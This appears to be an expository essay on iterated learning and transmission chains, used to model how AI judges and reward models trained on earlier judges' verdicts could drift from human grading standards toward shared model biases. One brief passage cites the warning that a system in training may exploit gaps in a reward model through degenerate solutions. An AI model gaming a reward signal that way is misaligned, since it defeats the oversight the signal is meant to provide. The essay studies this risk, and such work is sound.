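# Iterated learning and transmission chains as a model of drift in AI evaluators

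## Transmission chains and the question they raise for AI evaluators

A transmission chain is a sequence of people or machines in which each member receives material only from the previous member and passes on its own version, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have used these chains since the 1930s to study memory, and linguists have used them since the 1990s to study how languages get their structure. AI models that grade the work of other models now form similar chains, because they often learn how to grade from earlier models. If chains change the material in a predictable direction, automated grading could move away from the standards of the people who rely on it.

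The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in his book *Remembering* (1932) and called it serial reproduction. *The ROCK Tool* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) recounts a classic case in which Bartlett showed a participant a hieroglyph that resembled an owl and had them draw it from memory. Each later participant saw only the previous participant's drawing and drew that from memory, and the last one drew a cat.

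Everyone in the chain was trying to copy the picture. But when one person misremembered a stroke, the next person took the mistake to be part of the picture, and nobody later in the chain had the original owl drawing to check against.

Bartlett used stories as well as drawings. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* (Badham, Atkin and Castro, 2019) describes how people who had read an unfamiliar folk tale simplified it in recall and changed its details to fit their own knowledge and culture. Drawings could shift toward conventional ways of depicting things, according to *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014). The errors therefore had a direction, which copying error alone would not produce. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which each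 toolmaker copies the size of the previous maker's hand-axe with an error of up to 3% either way, a difference too small to see. Across many such chains, the sizes spread out but their average stays the same. Bartlett's participants, by contrast, tended to err in the same direction because they had similar expectations about what a picture or a story should be like.

A small lean in one direction adds up quickly. Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues (2021), in *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations*, ran Bartlett's procedure with a single dot on an image: each participant saw the dot, reproduced its position after a delay, and the next participant saw it wherever the last one had put it, for 20 rounds. An older model of spatial memory, which they take as their starting point, puts the remembered position R between the true position S and some prototypical spot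 P:

R = wS + (1 − w)P + n

Here w is the weight on what the person saw and n is random noise. If w is 0.9, one person moves the dot a tenth of the way toward P, a shift that noise could easily hide. After 20 people, the average distance from P is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12%, of the original distance. Langlois and colleagues went on to show that human memory is more complicated than this formula, but the shifts compound as long as the participants share a bias.

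### From copying to learning

Each step of a transmission chain is a generation. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* distinguishes the strict, linear form from looser designs. In a linear chain, information passes only from earlier generations to later ones, each learner has a single "cultural parent", and the roles of different generations never overlap in time. Critics object that real learners have several teachers and go back to them. Derex and colleagues accept this but defend the simplification as a way to isolate one influence at a time. The objection also matters for AI evaluators, because some of them have more than one parent.

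Iterated learning is a kind of transmission chain. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, defines it as learning from others who learned in the same way. The standard example is language. A child hears sentences but not the grammar behind them, so she has to infer a grammar that would account for what she heard. The next child then learns from the sentences she produces. Each generation passes on only its behaviour, so every learner has to infer the rule again.

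Behaviour usually fits more than one rule. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may infer doubling and continue with 16, or infer that the gaps grow by two and continue with 14. A learner's inductive bias is whatever inclines it towards one rule when the data fit both. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without one could never generalise beyond the examples it had seen.

The influence of the bias depends on how much data the learner sees. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls the limit on this data the bottleneck. In real life, a child must reconstruct the language of her community from limited data. The learner has to fill in whatever the data leave out.

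Bartlett used his method to study memory. According to Smith, linguists, above all Simon Kirby, rediscovered it in the late 1990s and early 2000s and used it to study why languages are compositional, meaning that the sense of a phrase comes from the senses of its parts. Kirby's example is "cyan pentagon", which readers understand at once although they have probably never seen it before. The linguists built computer simulations in which an artificial agent learned to pair strings of letters with meanings by observing a sample of another agent's pairings, then produced pairings for the next agent. The first agent learned from random pairs. A random language survives only if every learner sees every pair, but a language with regular parts can survive when learners see only a sample, because they can work out the rest. Compositional languages emerged in simulations that used very different learning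 programs, and up to a point they emerged faster when the bottleneck was tighter, meaning that each agent saw a smaller sample.

Kirby considers the sceptical reply that perhaps the programmers had built the outcome into the learning programs without noticing. This was hard to answer because nobody could say exactly what bias a given neural network brought to the task. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) replaced those programs with idealised learners whose bias is explicit. Each learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible language, and revises those probabilities using the data it receives. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain assumptions about how learners choose a language, the chain eventually produces each language with its prior probability, whatever language it started from. Bartlett could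 say after the fact that his participants had imposed their expectations on the material, but this result lets anyone who knows the learners' bias predict where the chain is heading.

The theory does not require human learners. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats a language model trained on its predecessor's output as one generation of iterated learning, with the model's inductive biases serving as the prior.

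### What an AI evaluator is

Some work that AI systems produce is easy to check, such as a program, which either runs or crashes. An essay, a summary or a piece of advice has no such test, so someone has to judge it. An AI evaluator is a system that does this judging, and it usually takes one of two forms.

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that developers use to score outputs, compare them, or mark them as pass or fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common set-ups. The judge can score a single answer, say from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. It can pick the better of two answers to the same question. It can also compare an answer with a supplied reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

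A reward model is narrower. Developers train it to predict which outputs people prefer, and it returns a single number, the reward. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the usual recipe: take a language model, fit it with an output for one number, and train it on pairs of outputs with a known preference, under what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two outputs, the model's probability that people prefer A is

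1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as well as possible.

The number then serves as a training signal. Another AI system produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out this arrangement as a way to make AI systems follow their users' intentions. They also warned that if the reward model captures most of what the user wants but misses part of it, the system in training may find degenerate solutions that exploit the omission. LLM judges supply training signals too, so a fault in either kind of evaluator can spread to the systems that learn from it.

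Many judges work from a rubric, a set of written criteria. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that developers increasingly write rubrics as checklists of yes/no questions. In one of their experimental tasks, judges grade reports on the security of a cloud computing system, and one question is whether the report recommends disabling anonymous access. Under the rule they mostly use, a report passes only if the judge answers yes to every question, so adding a single question can change which reports pass. *PReMISE* (2026) accordingly treats the same judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators.

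An evaluator's standard is the rule it uses to separate good outputs from bad ones. This rule may be in the rubric, in what the model learned during training, or partly in each. The evaluator should apply the human criteria, which are the standard that the people it serves want applied, as shown by their own judgments. These criteria are not perfectly precise, because human annotators contradict themselves and one another, particularly on hard cases.

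### Why evaluators learn from earlier evaluators

The most obvious reason is cost. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) introduces a set of consistency tests for judges and estimates that repeating them with human experts would cost about $81,981 and take 100 days. That covers checking judges once, on one benchmark. The estimate assumes $0.0022 per token (a word or a piece of one) and a pace of 260 tokens a minute, which works out to about 37 million tokens. The 100 days also assume nonstop work; one annotator working eight hours a day would need closer to 300.

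A developer who needs verdicts in bulk can get them from a model instead of from people. There is some reason to trust these verdicts, as *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) cites earlier studies that found substantial agreement between LLM judges and human preferences in dialogue, summarisation and other tasks. The verdicts then become training data for the next evaluator. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) lists several small judges trained either on human votes or on the verdicts of a much larger model. For *Codifying the Judge* (2026), researchers took 20,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had already labelled, relabelled them with small programs at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, and trained reward models on the relabelled pairs.

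*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains smaller judges on verdicts from a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, then tests them by how often they agree with that model. This design is sensible for a controlled experiment, which needs one fixed standard. Outside an experiment, the same test would show whether a judge had copied its teacher, but not whether the teacher was right.

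Another reason is that some work is too long or too technical for an unaided person to judge at any price. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling to address this. People first train an assistant on a task they can evaluate themselves. The assistant then helps them evaluate a more capable system on a harder task, that system helps with the next, and so on. Their example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling, track character development and assess the flow of the prose. The user then judges the novel with their help. Each of these assistant tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants for them in the same way.

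The user stays involved throughout this process, so it is not strictly a transmission chain. The assistants also do different jobs from the systems they help to evaluate, and do not necessarily pass on a whole standard. But the user does a smaller share of the work at each level, and Leike and colleagues describe the user as leaving more and more details to automated systems. They list as an important open question whether one system's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next, or whether developers can set up the training so that small mistakes die out, for instance by having several systems check one another.

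### Three judges in a row

An invented case shows the problem with the human part removed. A housing charity uses a chatbot to answer tenants' questions and wants an AI judge to tell good answers from bad. Its advisers read 5,000 pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. They like answers that tell tenants plainly when they have no claim to pursue. Judge 1 learns from their marks and agrees with them most of the time. But when two answers are about equally sound, it chooses the longer, more soothing one slightly more often.

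A year later the questions have changed and the charity wants a newer model as its judge. The advisers are busy, so Judge 1 marks 5,000 fresh pairs and Judge 2 learns from those. The year after that, Judge 2 marks the pairs for Judge 3, again without the advisers' input.

Each judge is a generation, and the 5,000 marked pairs are the bottleneck, which lets little information through. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a training example holds a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one, and training rewards the judge for matching the label. The reward does not use the reason for the preference, even where someone has written it down. Judge 2 therefore cannot tell which of Judge 1's marks reflect the advisers' standard and which reflect the taste for soothing answers. It has to infer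 one rule that covers all the marks, and where they fit more than one rule, its own inductive bias will determine which one it learns.

The charity's routine checks might not reveal a change either. Suppose Judge 1 matches the advisers on 95% of pairs, and each later judge matches its predecessor at the same rate. If the mismatches fall at random, Judge 3 still matches the advisers on about 86%, since some errors cancel. That would be wear, like the spreading sizes of the hand-axes. If the judges share a bias, the mismatches will collect in one kind of case, perhaps the one the advisers cared about, where an honest answer is short and unwelcome. The check against the predecessor gives 95% either way. The charity could distinguish wear from bias only by getting new verdicts from the advisers as an anchor from outside the chain.

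The question is whether a chain like this one would drift from the human criteria it began with toward the biases the models share, and how strong an anchor it would take to prevent that.

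## Why a chain of Bayesian learners ends at its prior

*A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2005) shows why a chain ends at its learners' prior when the learners are Bayesian, meaning that they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The rule combines the prior of each possible explanation with its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were right. A learner multiplies the two for every explanation and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. With h for an explanation (or hypothesis) and d for the data:

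P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

The result is the posterior, and P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses. *Model 16*, a tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning, illustrates the rule with a headache. In its made-up figures, dehydration causes headaches with probability 0.9 and a brain tumour with probability 0.8, so the headache is weak evidence for one over the other. But dehydration is much more common, with a prior of 0.4 compared with 0.1 for a tumour. With indigestion as the third candidate, the posterior is 0.73 for dehydration and 0.16 for a tumour.

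### One judge, two verdicts

Suppose an AI judge applies one of two standards. The strict standard, S, fails a borderline answer with probability 0.8. The lenient standard, L, fails it with probability 0.2. A new judge learns its standard from two of its predecessor's verdicts on borderline answers. Its prior probability is 0.3 for S and 0.7 for L.

If both verdicts are fails, their likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under S and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under L. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.192 and 0.028, and the posterior on S is 0.192 / 0.220 = 0.873. The other cases work the same way:

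| Verdicts seen | Probability under S | Probability under L | Posterior on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fails | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.873 |
| One fail, one pass | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.300 |
| Two passes | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.026 |

Most of the drift comes from the middle row. A split pair of verdicts is equally likely under both standards, so the judge learns nothing from it and falls back on its prior. This happens about a third of the time, whatever standard the predecessor held.

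In their longer 2007 paper, Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a rule. Here each fail multiplies the odds on S by four and each pass divides them by four. The odds start at 3 to 7, so S becomes the favourite only when fails outnumber passes, and L stays the favourite when they are equal. They also warn against assuming that the prior is inborn. It stands for everything that makes a rule easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits, experience in other areas and the quirks of a general-purpose learning method.

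The judge still has to choose one standard. The main theorem is about samplers, which choose each standard with its posterior probability. After two fails, a sampler chooses S 87% of the time and L 13% of the time.

### From one judge to the next

If a judge holds S, how likely is its successor to hold S too? The answer has to cover every pair of verdicts the successor might see. Write Q(h′ | h) for the probability that a learner adopts rule h′ when its teacher held h. Then

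Q(h′ | h) = Σ P(h′ | d) P(d | h)

where the sum runs over all possible data d. For the two standards this gives

Q(S | S) = 0.64 × 0.873 + 0.32 × 0.300 + 0.04 × 0.026 ≈ 0.656

Q(S | L) = 0.04 × 0.873 + 0.32 × 0.300 + 0.64 × 0.026 ≈ 0.148

This sum removes the individual verdicts from the calculation, leaving a sequence of standards in which each depends only on the one before. Such a sequence is called a Markov chain.

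Let the chain begin with a teacher who certainly holds S. The first judge holds S with probability 0.656. The second can get there in two ways, by learning S from a strict judge or by picking it up mistakenly from a lenient one:

0.656 × 0.656 + 0.344 × 0.148 ≈ 0.48

The same step gives a probability of 0.39 for the third judge, 0.35 for the fourth and 0.32 for the fifth. By the tenth judge it is 0.301, and it never falls below 0.30. The verdicts alone would show the failure rate on borderline answers falling from 80% to 59%, then 49%, then 44% over the first three generations, and eventually to 38%.

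### The proof

The probability of a strict judge stops changing at 0.30 because equal numbers of chains then switch in each direction. Suppose that in some generation of a thousand separate chains, 300 judges are strict and 700 are lenient. About 34.4% of the strict judges have lenient successors, so 103 chains move from S to L. About 14.8% of the lenient judges have strict successors, so 103 chains move from L to S. The next generation therefore still has 300 strict judges and 700 lenient ones, though not all in the same chains as before.

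Griffiths and Kalish proved that this holds for any set of rules and any prior. Suppose the current learner holds each rule h with exactly its prior probability P(h). The probability that this learner produces data d is then

Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(d)

summed over the rules, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. The next learner adopts rule h′ with probability

Σ P(h′ | d) P(d) = Σ [P(d | h′) P(h′) / P(d)] P(d) = P(h′) Σ P(d | h′) = P(h′)

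summed over the data. P(d) cancels, and the last sum equals one because the teacher must produce some data or other. So the next learner also holds each rule with its prior probability, and so does everyone after that. This makes the prior the stationary distribution of the chain.

When a teacher's hypothesis is drawn from the learner's prior, the learner sees, on average, the data it expected. Individual learners still update toward or away from any given hypothesis, but these updates cancel out on average.

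That shows only that a chain at the prior stays there. To show that it gets there from any starting point, Griffiths and Kalish use a standard theorem about Markov chains. It requires that the chain can eventually move from any rule to any other, and that it does not run round a fixed cycle. With only two rules, the endpoint also follows directly from the traffic between them:

long-run probability of S = Q(S | L) / (Q(S | L) + Q(L | S)) = 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.344) = 0.30

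The chain ends at the prior rather than the original standard, even though the first judge learned from that standard directly. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the starting data are a single piece of information, while the prior is applied again at every generation.

Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 paper points out that iterated learning is a form of Gibbs sampling, a statistical method for drawing random values from a joint distribution. A Gibbs sampler fixes all but one quantity, draws that one at random given the others, and then moves on to the next. After enough rounds, the values behave like draws from the joint distribution. In iterated learning, the two quantities are a rule h and a set of data d. A teacher draws data given a rule, and a learner draws a rule given the data. The joint distribution is P(d | h) P(h), in which the rules alone follow the prior, P(h). Results about Gibbs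 samplers therefore also apply to chains of learners, including the result that the distance to the final distribution shrinks geometrically.

### What it means to end at the prior

A chain of samplers keeps switching between rules instead of settling on the one the learners favour. In the example, a chain that has run for a long time still uses the strict rule, S, three times in ten. It stays with S for about 2.9 generations at a time, then with L for about 6.8. The probability of each rule does converge, and it can be observed as a proportion across many chains or over a very long run of one.

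The theorem also implies that a chain can drift away from a standard its judges favour. If the same chain starts with a teacher who certainly holds L, the favoured standard, the probability of S rises from zero to 0.15, then 0.22, then 0.26. A charity whose advisers were lenient at the start would still find a strict judge at the end of a long chain three times in ten.

Griffiths and Kalish tested the prediction on a small version of the compositional languages from the linguists' simulations. Their learners could choose among 260 languages for naming four meanings. Four of these languages were compositional, and the other 256 paired words with meanings arbitrarily. Compositional languages were common in the chain when the prior gave the four together half its weight, and rare when it gave them only 1%. With the first prior, the long-run frequencies were the same whether each learner saw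 one, three or ten examples. On this account, repeated learning adds no preference for structure beyond what the learners bring with them. Griffiths and Kalish concluded that researchers should study the assumptions built into the learning programs and treat iteration as only the mechanism by which those assumptions take effect.

They thought the conclusion applied beyond language, to legends, religious concepts and social norms. It would also apply to a grading standard passed from judge to judge, if the conditions of the theorem hold.

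### The conditions

The result requires each learner to have only one teacher. Griffiths and Kalish extend it to a large population, but each learner still takes its data from a single randomly chosen member. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, simulated generations of several samplers who pooled their output, so that each member of the next generation learned from a mixture. The chain no longer ended at the prior, because the learners interpret a mixture, such as one of strict and lenient verdicts, as though a single rule had produced it. The difference between the chain's outcome and the prior grew with the size of the population, and was larger when the prior was lopsided and the rules sharply different.

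It can also be small. If every generation in the two-standard example had two judges, each giving one of the two verdicts, S would end at about 0.275 instead of 0.30.

The learners must also know how each rule generates data. In the example, the judges know that a strict predecessor fails 80% of borderline answers. Suppose they believed that strict judges fail 90% and lenient ones 10%, while the true figures remained 80% and 20%. They would treat each verdict as stronger evidence than it is, and S would end at 0.33. So a modest error of this kind moves the endpoint a little but does not preserve the original standard.

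For the chain to end at the prior, all the learners must share that prior. *When extremists win* reports that in mixed populations, the learners with the most extreme biases often distort the outcome. The amount of data per generation must also stay fixed. If it grows quickly enough, the prior is still stationary, but the chain may never reach it.

Finally, every rule must be reachable. If S failed every borderline answer and L passed every one, a single verdict would identify the standard with certainty. Each judge would then copy its predecessor perfectly, and the chain would stay where it began. A rule with a prior of zero is a worse problem for anyone hoping to preserve a standard, because no evidence will lead a learner to adopt it. If the judges give the human criteria a prior of zero, the chain loses them at the first step.

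### How fast the original standard fades

The theorem is about the long run, and a developer might replace a judge only a few times. For two rules, the speed depends on a single number,

λ = 1 − Q(S | L) − Q(L | S) = 1 − 0.148 − 0.344 ≈ 0.51

Each generation multiplies the chain's distance from its endpoint by 0.51, roughly halving it. The chain starts 0.70 above its endpoint of 0.30, so after n generations the probability of S is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.51ⁿ.

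With more verdicts per generation, judges identify their predecessor's standard more reliably and λ rises towards one. Griffiths and Kalish state the rule the other way round: the less informative the data, the faster the chain converges to the prior. The endpoint stays where it was, since nothing in the proof depends on how much data d contains. For the two standards the figures are:

| Verdicts per generation | λ | Probability of S after three generations | Generations to halve the distance | Endpoint |
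|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 154 | 0.30 |

The last row is a serious objection to drawing practical conclusions from the theorem alone. With twenty informative verdicts per generation, the chain is still almost certain to be strict after three replacements, and nobody will run it for 154 replacements. The charity's judges learned from 5,000 marked pairs, which looks like more than enough.

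But only informative verdicts count. In the 2007 paper, Griffiths and Kalish work through a case in which two languages agree on some objects and differ on others. An utterance about an object on which they agree leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged. Similarly, strict and lenient judges will both pass an excellent answer and both fail a dreadful one. If a judge learns from a thousand verdicts but only two concern borderline answers, it forgets its predecessor's standard at the speed shown in the second row. So the charity would need to know whether hundreds of its 5,000 pairs separate the advisers' standard from the taste for soothing answers, or as few as three.

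### Standards that differ by degree

Two sharply different standards are also an easy case, because a judge's bias can be a matter of degree. It can be slightly too generous, or favor long answers slightly too much. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, worked out what happens when people pass on a quantity, such as the width of a fish that each person reproduces from memory.

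Let the learners' prior be a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let what they see be subject to normally distributed noise with standard deviation σₓ. A learner who sees the value x will on average pass on

λx + (1 − λ)μ₀, where λ = 1 / (1 + σₓ²/σ₀²)

This has the same form as the formula for remembered dots, with λ in place of the weight w. It also explains the size of the weight, because people should trust what they saw more when their perception is sharp and their expectations are vague. Each generation multiplies the expected distance from the prior mean by λ.

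Suppose a family of judges expects essays to deserve 7 out of 10, give or take 1, and a judge's mark reveals its opinion to within 0.5. Then λ is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the first teacher gives an essay 4, the first judge gives it 4.6 on average, the second 5.1, the third 5.5 and the tenth 6.7.

Each of these judges is acting reasonably, because when the information is noisy and most essays deserve about 7, shading a mark towards 7 makes it more accurate on average. Xu and Griffiths make this point about memory, where such a bias corrects for noise. The problem is that the next learner treats the corrected value as a fresh observation and corrects it again.

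More data helps less here than it did with two standards. If each judge sees ten independent marks of the same essay instead of one, the distance takes about 28 generations to halve. With twenty marks it takes 56, so doubling the data doubles the time. In the table above, going from ten to twenty raised the figure from 12 generations to 154. The effect is smaller here because, although a handful of verdicts can rule out a standard that is far away, a continuous scale always has neighbouring standards that fit the data almost equally well. A chain can therefore move towards its prior in small steps while each judge stays very close to the last.

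### Learners who pick the most probable rule

Bayes' rule determines a learner's posterior but doesn't require the learner to sample from it. After a split pair of verdicts, the judge in the example gives L a posterior of 0.7, and because it samples, it adopts S three times in ten. This may seem odd, since a maximiser, which always takes the rule with the highest posterior, has the best chance of choosing the rule its teacher held. With teachers drawn from the prior, a maximiser in the example matches its teacher 86% of the time and a sampler 79%.

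Yet the strict standard does much worse among maximisers. Two fails lead a maximiser to S, and anything else leads it to L. A strict judge therefore has a strict successor with probability 0.64, and a lenient judge has one with probability 0.04. The formula for two rules gives the endpoint:

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.36) = 0.10

The extra accuracy all came from L, which now survives each generation with probability 0.96.

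If each judge sees only one verdict, a fail raises the posterior on S to 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63, and a pass lowers it to 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.10. The maximiser therefore becomes strict after a fail and lenient after a pass. The probability of becoming strict is 0.8 after a strict teacher and 0.2 after a lenient one, so the long-run probability of being strict is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.50. Neither the prior nor the starting point affects this result, so starting the chain with S still does not preserve it.

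The final value of S can vary erratically with the number of verdicts. It is 0.50 for any odd number, 0.13 for four and 0.16 for ten. These maximisers use the prior only to break ties, which cannot occur with an odd number of verdicts.

When the prior only breaks ties, its strength doesn't matter. With two verdicts, a chain of maximisers ends up holding S 10% of the time for any prior on S between about 0.06 and 0.50. A prior of 0.49 is almost neutral, and a chain of samplers with that prior would hold S 49% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish found that maximisers were similarly insensitive to the prior's strength in their example with two languages.

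*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, bases its explanation of linguistic structure on this effect. They published it again in 2007 as a journal article with the same title. In the linguists' simulations, the size of the bottleneck had largely determined whether regular languages emerged, but Griffiths and Kalish had just proved that it makes no difference to the endpoint for samplers. To explain the difference, Dowman and colleagues suggested that the simulated learners were probably closer to maximisers.

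Their model has four meanings, and a language assigns each meaning to one of four classes, such as patterns for forming the past tense. A language is completely regular if it puts all four meanings in the same class, as four of the 256 possible languages do. The learners' prior favours regularity only slightly, making a completely regular language 1.7 times as probable as a completely irregular one. Together the four completely regular languages have a prior probability of 2.3%.

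Chains of maximisers gave the regular languages a far larger share than that. Regular languages made up 58% of the stationary distribution when each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six, and 84% with three. Dowman and colleagues report that the strength of the prior often had no effect on the outcome, and that its ranking of the languages mattered most.

A tighter bottleneck strengthened the bias in their model, whereas cutting two verdicts to one removed it in the judges example. Ties again explain the difference. A learner who sees three examples must miss at least one of the four meanings, so several languages always fit the data equally well and the prior decides between them. A single verdict on a borderline answer always favours one standard over the other, and a prior of 0.3 is too weak to overturn it. Ferdinand and Zuidema found the same reversal with three rules whose priors were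 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Maximisers who saw one observation ended up with each rule a third of the time. With two observations, the shares were 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03. Maximisers can therefore amplify their biases a great deal, but the outcome depends on which rules are available and how often the data leave the choice open.

The distinction between samplers and maximisers matters less for quantities. Xu and Griffiths show that maximisers also drift towards the prior mean, at the same rate, and differ only in how widely the chain scatters around it. For the essay marks, the long-run standard deviation is about 1.1 for samplers and 0.8 for maximisers. If maximisers also reproduce their estimates without any noise, the chain moves to the prior mean without scatter. Xu and Griffiths set that version aside as a poor description of people, but it is more plausible for a program that gives the same output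 every time.

### Samplers or maximisers?

Whether learners sample or maximise determines what we can infer from a finished chain. If they sample, the mix of rules at the end directly reflects their biases, but if they maximise, a nearly universal rule may reflect only a weak preference. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes from the second possibility that the strength of a bias might be unrelated to how strongly it shows up in the world's languages. Smith and Kirby, in *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure*, present the two results as rival claims about how innate bias relates to linguistic structure.

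The best evidence that people sample is a habit psychologists call probability matching. Someone who has learned that a lamp lights up red 70% of the time will often guess red on about 70% of trials, although guessing red every time would be right more often. Griffiths and Kalish describe the habit as well established in human learning, but add that researchers had not explored in depth whether it extends to learning a language. Dowman and colleagues, however, argue that maximising might seem more rational, since it gives learners the best chance of ending up with the same language as their teacher.

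A learner could also sample but favour the more probable hypothesis more strongly than its posterior does, for instance by squaring the posterior odds before choosing. With two verdicts, a chain of such judges would hold S about 22% of the time, compared with 30% for samplers and 10% for maximisers.

It is equally unclear whether AI models behave as samplers or maximisers. Griffiths and Kalish mention in passing that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks, can be interpreted as a form of maximising. Training also produces one set of weights rather than a spread of alternatives, which would suggest treating a judge trained on its predecessor's verdicts as a maximiser. A judge that reads a few verdicts in its prompt and writes a rubric, choosing each word partly at random, looks more like a sampler. Both descriptions are guesses based on how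 the systems work. Testing them would mean giving many copies of a model the same ambiguous verdicts and counting how often the copies infer each standard.

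## What chains of people have shown

The theorem describes ideal learners who follow Bayes' rule exactly, which people do not. Experimenters can still test its main prediction on people by choosing a task where earlier research has established what people tend to expect, then starting chains from very different material. If the prediction holds, the chains should all end up near that expectation.

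Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky ran such a test in 2007 with 288 psychology students. Each student saw a horizontal bar, guessed the height of a vertical bar that went with it, and then saw the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student did 50 more without corrections, half of them with bars they had not seen before. The next student in the chain learned from those 50 answers as if they were correct. No student knew that someone else would learn from their answers.

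The first student in each chain learned one of four patterns: the height rose steadily with the width, fell steadily, followed a U-shaped curve, or was unrelated to the width. Eight chains of nine students started from each pattern. Earlier studies had found that people tend to guess a rising straight line before any training, and that they need the least training to learn it.

Of the 32 chains, 28 moved to the rising line, usually within a few generations. Three ended on the falling line and one never settled. The falling line also appeared for a while in three chains that had started from the U-shaped curve or from random pairs, as expected if people give it a small share of their prior. But 32 short chains are too few to measure that share, or to confirm that the chains had reached their stationary distribution, as the experimenters acknowledged. They are also too few to distinguish samplers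 with a strong preference for rising lines from maximisers with a weak one.

The speed of the change is surprising because 50 corrected examples are more than enough to identify a falling line. Yet only two of the eight chains that began with a falling line settled on it. The students saw each example once, and the program accepted any answer within five units on a 100-unit scale, so the students picked up much less information than the examples contained.

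### Categories with a known order of difficulty

*Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning* (Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, 2006) used a task for which psychologists had a detailed ranking of people's biases. Participants looked at drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, giving eight possible amoebae. A "species" was any set of four, so there were 70 possible species, which fall into six types.

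In a Type I species, a single feature decides membership, such as having a black nucleus. Type II requires two features. Types III, IV and V follow a one-feature rule with an exception, and in Type VI no two members share more than one feature. A classic 1961 study found that Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II, then Types III to V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI.

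Each chain used a single participant, who saw two members of a species and picked the species from the 15 possible ones that contained both. The computer then drew two members of the chosen species and showed them to the same participant in the next round. Each participant completed six chains in parallel for ten rounds, one from each type, mixed with control trials in which the examples did not depend on earlier choices. A second experiment used three examples, which left five possible species.

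| Type | Number of species | Share if all species were equally likely | Estimated prior, two examples | Estimated prior, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 6 | 9% | 69% | 65% |
| II | 6 | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| III | 24 | 34% | 5% | 4% |
| IV | 8 | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| V | 24 | 34% | 8% | 6% |
| VI | 2 | 3% | 4% | 4% |

With two examples, the chains reached roughly the estimated prior within two or three rounds from every starting type. With three examples, they approached it more slowly and were still moving after ten rounds. The theorem predicts both results, since more data should slow a chain without changing where it ends up.

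The Bayesian model's correlation with the choices in the first experiment was 0.997. Griffiths and colleagues estimated the prior from the same people's choices in the same task, which makes the correlation less impressive. They also left out 48 of the 117 participants, whom they classified as answering at random. The correlation shows that a chain's path follows from how people make single choices. The independent evidence that the endpoint reflects a real bias is the 1961 ranking, which the results match except for Type VI.

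### Languages that lose their distinctions

In both of those experiments, nobody had to use what they had learned. A 2008 experiment on invented languages by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith shows why this matters. They combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement to make 27 pictures, and gave each one a random label. The first participant learned the labels for some of the pictures and then had to label all 27, including the ones they had not seen. The next participant learned from a subset of those answers, and so on for ten people.

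In the first version of the experiment, the languages became easier to learn by losing words. People reused a few labels for many pictures, so a label no longer identified a single picture. In the second version, the experimenters secretly removed ambiguous labels before passing the language on, and the labels developed parts with their own meanings. Kirby and colleagues show a chain in which, by the tenth generation, "nehoplo" meant a black circle bouncing and "lakipilu" a blue triangle looping. The first part gave the colour, the second the shape and the third the movement, as in the compositional languages of the linguists' simulations.

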